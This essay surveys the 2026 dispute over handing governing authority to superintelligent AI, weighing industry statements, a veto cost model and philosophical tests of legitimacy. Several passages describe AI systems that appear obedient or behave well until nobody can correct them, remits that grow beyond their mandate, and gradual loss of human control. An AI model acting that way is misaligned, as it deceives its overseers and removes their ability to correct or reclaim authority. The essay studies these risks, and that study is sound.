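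Yudkowsky's proposal required the system to work out what everyone alive would want. Alexander's fifth arrangement lets the AI choose a direction for itself and for humanity, so it depends even more on the people who decide that the AI is aligned. They would be in the Last Judge's position, and Alexander's phrase "to our own satisfaction" does not identify them.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) also defends handover, and goes further by arguing that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Such a system could correct a moral mistake its makers shared. It could also arrive at values nobody had tested, and people would then have to decide whether it had made moral progress or gone wrong.

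### Consent and inevitability

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, published her reply on 11 November, when she had lived in San Francisco for three weeks. Someone who builds AI at a large company had told her that permanent rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. He thought AI rule was much better than everyone dying.

Teslo objects that even if the handover went well, people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She can't see what democracy would mean there or when most of humanity would have consented to the arrangement. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough to be trusted with that power. And she sees no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another if AI did all the work.

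Alexander could answer the point about consent by proposing that voters be asked first, as electing an AI would require. But one generation can't consent for the next, and under the fifth arrangement the next generation might have no way to reverse the decision.

Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the companies. The estimates are impressions from conversations, not survey results, and they count both people who welcome handover and people who are resigned to it.

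Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, is mainly concerned with people who are resigned to AI taking control. In a Harvard lecture in October, he said the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governing bodies and companies. He called this a "silent consensus" and urged his audience to reject it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying it is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good. In November, OpenAI published an adapted version of the lecture, Ball (2026), *The Silent Consensus*, noting that the views were his own.

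This does not answer Alexander's argument, because he thinks handover might be good. It is a stronger reply to the man Teslo quotes. If every company expects its rivals to let AI run things, each has a reason to do so first, which makes the prediction more likely to come true. The OpenAI researcher who posts as roon still thinks the pressure is real. He says that it is easy to oppose handoff in principle, but that the organisations that handed more of themselves over to AI have done best, whatever their original goals.

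### Amodei's reply to Axios

Anthropic became the focus of the dispute in late November. Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by Axios on 25 November, that some of the company's employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She attributed this to people familiar with internal discussions. She also cited an Anthropic product slide from several years earlier, revealed during litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Rival executives were objecting in public without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept handing society over to AI, and Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

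Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

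Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he thinks the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI.

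He distinguished governing from particular tasks that AI may increasingly automate, such as driving, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He would consider limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because progress might then outrun people's ability to control it. According to a second 凤凰网 report, he also thinks some uses of AI should be slowed or paused to protect jobs, and that people may want to keep doing some things themselves even where AI does them better.

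The distinction is clear for a cancer drug, which a regulator can test and a patient can refuse, but less clear for the power grid. A system that runs the grid from start to finish is automating a task, but when it cuts off three valleys on the coldest nights, it is also deciding who loses power to keep electricity cheap for everyone else. Amodei would presumably want people to make that decision, but they would first have to notice it. Korinek and Balwit found the same difficulty in separating ends from means.

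Amodei accused his rivals of adopting slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much as his own. He has a point about the products, since AI writes most of the new code at OpenAI and Google as well as at Anthropic. Ball and Altman also work for a competitor, and the dispute broke out just as Anthropic was selling shares to the public, but none of this makes their objections wrong.

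### Whether to believe him

Mowshowitz checked Amodei's reply against his earlier public statements and found it consistent with them. The closest thing to a counterexample he found was a slide from a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. He doubts the slide had full corporate approval. He also calls the Axios framing uncharitable, because everyone who uses an AI agent already gives it some power to decide.

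Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. According to Parekh, one of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". This is evidence about Brown's views, but it matters more for the company's future than whether Amodei is sincere, because a chief executive can oppose handover while his company builds the systems that would make it hard to avoid.

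The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build such a technology, and that Amodei has made that choice for everyone. The public may then comment on the details, as about 1,000 Americans did on Claude's constitution in 2023. Lovely also objects to Amodei's timing. In September Amodei called joint oversight by democratic governments "the work of years", although he has written that AI equal to a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as next year.

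Amodei has called for a slower pace partly so that society can have a say, which partly answers Lovely's objection. But Lovely's main point still applies to every company in the race, including those whose executives denounced handover in November. Lovely asks whether any public would vote, in a citizens' assembly or a referendum, to allow recursive self-improvement, and no government has held such a vote.

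There is little survey evidence on handing decisions to AI. Williams calls the idea extremely unpopular with the public. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) mentions a recent poll in which a large majority would reject a carefree life as AI's well-kept pets, but does not identify the poll. Few people would agree to be a pet, whatever they thought of an elected AI that they could vote out. The American polls in which most adults wanted AI development to slow down did not ask who should govern.

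### Is there a stable alternative?

Mowshowitz doesn't want handover either, but he thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or too unstable to last. In his view, most AI companies understand that people don't want handover, have nothing better to offer, and hope that somebody will find a solution later with the help of wiser AI.

The instability comes from competition. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that as AI improves, refusing to defer to it becomes uncompetitive for more and more decisions, and that people eventually can't control sufficiently capable systems anyway. A bank that waits for a committee to approve every trade will lose to one that doesn't. Armies face the same pressure, because a slower decision can lose a battle, and Amodei himself has said that democracies may need fully autonomous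 weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.

Some researchers still defend human control. Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed Ball's silent consensus. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using trusted AI systems to monitor the others, so that aligned systems stay ahead and misaligned ones never become capable enough to endanger the world. Barak accepts that people will lose control on the present path. Mowshowitz replies that even the better path needs a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. OpenAI's proposed limits on the gap between AI and people would be such a cap if anyone specified and enforced them.

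The strongest candidate for a counterexample is probably the plan in *AI 2040*, because it changes companies' incentives instead of asking companies to resist them. But people in that plan use the pause mainly to prepare a better handover, which supports Mowshowitz. His own exception also faces competition, because a country that agreed not to build superintelligence would need much the same inspections to know that its rivals were holding back too. His claim is best read as a challenge that nobody has yet met, since a counterexample may be possible even if nobody has thought of it.

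### When a veto is worth having

Mills reports that supporters of handover often point to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less. By the same reasoning, an oversight body should stop overruling a system that makes better decisions than it does. Whether the body should do so depends on how often the system is wrong, how well the body can spot those errors, and how bad a mistake would be.

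Compared with approving everything, a veto pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

Here *p* is the chance that a plan is bad, *d* the chance that the panel catches a bad plan, and *L* the loss it then avoids. On the other side, *f* is the chance that the panel wrongly refuses a good plan, and *B* is the benefit people lose when it does. In these invented cases, the panel wrongly refuses 20% of good plans, each of which would have brought a benefit of 1:

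| Case | Bad plans | Bad plans caught | Loss from a bad plan | Expected loss avoided | Expected benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre system | 10% | 60% | 10 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Better system | 1% | 20% | 10 | 0.02 | 0.198 |
| Better system, irreversible plan | 1% | 20% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.198 |

In the first case the veto is clearly worth having. In the second the system makes fewer mistakes and they are harder to detect, though not necessarily because it hides them on purpose, so the veto does about ten times as much harm as it prevents. A rational panel would stop refusing such plans and correct the occasional bad one afterwards. It can't correct an irreversible plan, and when the loss rises to 1,000, the veto prevents about ten times the harm it does.

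A panel could therefore leave repair schedules and prices to the system and reserve its own veto for plans that would dismantle the old grid or give the system control of the backup generators.

But in the last row, the panel refuses 20% of bad plans and 20% of good ones, so it does no better than refusing plans at random. Random refusals help only because approving a plan has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −9, so the panel should refuse all of them.

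A human veto is the best arrangement only if the panel can tell good plans from bad. Suppose it catches 60% of bad irreversible plans and refuses 20% of good ones. The panel then does best to refuse every plan if more than about one in 500 is bad, and to approve every plan if fewer than about one in 3,000 is bad. Judging each plan individually gives a better result only between those two rates, and that range narrows as the panel gets worse at spotting bad plans.

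The panel would also need to know how often the system's plans are bad. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in 3,000 is bad, it would need to see about 9,000 plans in a row without a bad one. Self-driving cars can build such a record because they make millions of trips and a crash harms only a few people. No society could test 9,000 irreversible plans. The panel could look at the system's record on reversible plans, but a system with aims of its own might behave well until nobody could correct it.

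### Does better judgement give a right to decide?

Three political philosophers give different accounts of what would follow if the panel somehow learned that the system does judge better. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* draws on all three.

Joseph Raz's account is the most favourable to handover. Under his "service conception", an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have. For example, a ship's captain already has reason to avoid sandbanks, and she avoids them more reliably by following a harbour pilot who knows where they are. She doesn't need to understand how the pilot chooses a course, but she does need evidence that ships with pilots arrive safely. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and many people would include their choice of government among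 these.

Raz's test could justify obeying an AI on many individual questions. According to Rost, the test works only where people can still judge the authority's record for themselves. After a superintelligence has run the grid for ten years, factories will have moved to wherever power is cheapest, and nobody will know how the continent would have done under human management. Central banks also change the economies by which people judge them, but outside economists can follow their reasoning well enough to argue about it.

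David Estlund replies that expertise doesn't make someone the boss. A dietitian may know much better than you do what you should eat, but she has no right to lock your fridge. Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but denies that this gives them authority over people who could reasonably reject their claim to it. Hardly anyone would dispute a superintelligence's expertise in electrical engineering, but people in the three valleys could reasonably dispute its judgement about how much their heating matters compared with other people's bills. Its expertise alone wouldn't oblige them to accept that judgement.

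An election might supply one, as it does for a president who knows less than his advisers. Estlund's objection is therefore stronger against Alexander's fifth arrangement than against an elected AI with a fixed term.

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. This requires reasons for using power that citizens can understand and accept. A judge's 200-page opinion can meet this standard even if few people read it, but a superintelligence's reasoning might not if no human could follow it.

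A defender of handover can answer that Rawls's test applies to the constitution, not to every decision made under it. Citizens who don't understand the settings at which a power line disconnects might still endorse a constitution that lets an AI choose them, because they understand that the AI has prevented blackouts. This seems right for power lines, but their reason for endorsing it would be the AI's record, so they would still need a way to check that record without relying on the AI.

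### A limited role for a superintelligence

Rost tested whether limits could make a governing superintelligence acceptable. The system in the test has a much narrower role than Alexander's "God". It has authority over only one defined area, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty, while national and local governments keep all other powers. People can suspend, replace or dissolve it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job.

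The test has six dimensions, each a condition that Rost considers necessary:

| Dimension | What it requires | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible basis for authority | Fails, because people can't assess reasons they can't follow |
| Accountability | Openness, answers to overseers, and real sanctions | Badly weakened, though better tools might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Unsolved, but open to technical progress |
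| Non-domination | The governed can effectively contest what it does | Fails, because the capability gap itself gives it unchecked power |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | Fails, because its remit tends to grow |
| Resilience | Government still works if the system breaks | Fails, because everything in its area depends on one system |

The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if they never do, as with a slave whose master is kind. Pettit's standard therefore counts against even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence if people can't effectively contest its decisions. People can reduce domination in an ordinary institution by restructuring it or replacing its officials, but neither helps when the danger comes from the difference in ability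 between people and a superintelligence.

The failure of subsidiarity is the easiest to imagine. Legislators see that the system handles treaties well and vote to give it fisheries, then water. In a crisis it acts outside its remit, and legislators approve afterwards because the result is good. Problems also overlap, so a system responsible for water can always find a reason to get involved in farming. People might agree to every step and still end up with an arrangement none of them would have chosen at the start.

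Rost thinks institutions could repair the last two failures in the table. Courts could enforce the limits of the system's remit, and several systems could check one another, although systems built from one model might share its mistakes. For legitimacy and non-domination, Rost thinks political theory needs ideas it doesn't yet have.

One objection is that the result was inevitable, because Rost took the dimensions from democratic and republican theory and then applied them to something defined as beyond its overseers' understanding. Rost answers that the same test gives mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks and emergency governments, so it doesn't reject everything. That is a fair defence of the test, but it won't persuade someone who shares Alexander's view of the state and cares mainly about results. Rost calls the argument from results the best case for rule by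 AI, and suggests limiting any such system to areas where people can judge the outcomes.

### Keeping the power to take authority back

Many disagreements about handover are about whether people could reverse it. A society that lets an AI run its grid for five years has delegated a job if it keeps a working way to stop, but otherwise it has given up the decision for good, regardless of its laws.

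In emergencies, Rome sometimes gave a dictator almost complete power for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days. Rost notes that the arrangement relied not only on the time limit but also on the people around the dictator, who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. A superintelligence might have no comparable reason to fear anyone.

In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo (2026) explains how people could lose the ability to stop before they notice. A trust handoff happens when AI systems could do great harm if they chose to, and people rely on them not to. A decision handoff happens when the systems make the important decisions. The trust handoff usually comes first, possibly much earlier. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the point of no return comes around September 2027, while the AI still appears obedient and people still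 give the orders. A commenter on Kokotajlo's piece adds that a president who makes every decision from an AI's briefings has already made a disguised decision handoff.

Dependence can also build up without a hostile system. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and economies have served people reasonably well because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. A state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which brings them more wealth. Kulveit and colleagues think this could make the loss of human influence effectively irreversible, even if no AI sought power.

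The cost of stopping can rise in the same way. Suppose taking the grid back from the system would cost 1 unit in the first year, and this cost doubles every two years as engineers retire and equipment comes to depend on the system. Suppose also that leaving a serious fault in place would cost 10 units. If people found the fault in the seventh year, they would gain by taking the grid back, which would cost 8. In the ninth year it would cost 16, so they would do better to leave the fault in place.

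To keep that cost down, the continent would have to continue paying for things that look wasteful while the system works well. Engineers would have to run each region themselves for a few weeks a year, using equipment the system didn't control. The delegation could also expire unless people renewed it, so anyone who wanted to extend it would have to argue for it again. The engineers' practice matters more than the expiry date, because the date gives little protection if the power fails when the system stops.

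People would also need to know how much they had already delegated. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research wants AI companies to tell governments how much of their work on new models they have automated. Redwood Research advises deferring to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, which would leave a smaller gap in ability for people to close if they wanted to take the job back.

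The AI might also return authority on its own. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* imagines systems that finish a limited task and hand back control, or that realise they couldn't remain trustworthy if they became more capable. A system might even discover that its values were wrong and honestly say so. The essay considers such a return likely enough that people should keep their decision-making institutions during a handoff, so that somebody is able to take the work back. A parliament that hasn't made a difficult decision in 20 years might be unable to do so.
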